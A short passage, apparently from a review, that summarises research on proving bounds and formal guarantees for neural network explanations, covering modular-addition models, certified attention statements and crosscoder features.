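Later researchers proved useful bounds for models that do modular addition (arithmetic on a clock face) and related algebra. More detailed explanations gave better bounds, so the method can also measure how good an explanation is, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using it that way. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove statements about where a transformer directs its attention, but only for small changes around one input. *Interactions Between Crosscoder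 Features* (2026) looks for explanations with a sparse crosscoder, which separates a model's internal activity into features, but leaves turning its findings into a formal proof to future work.
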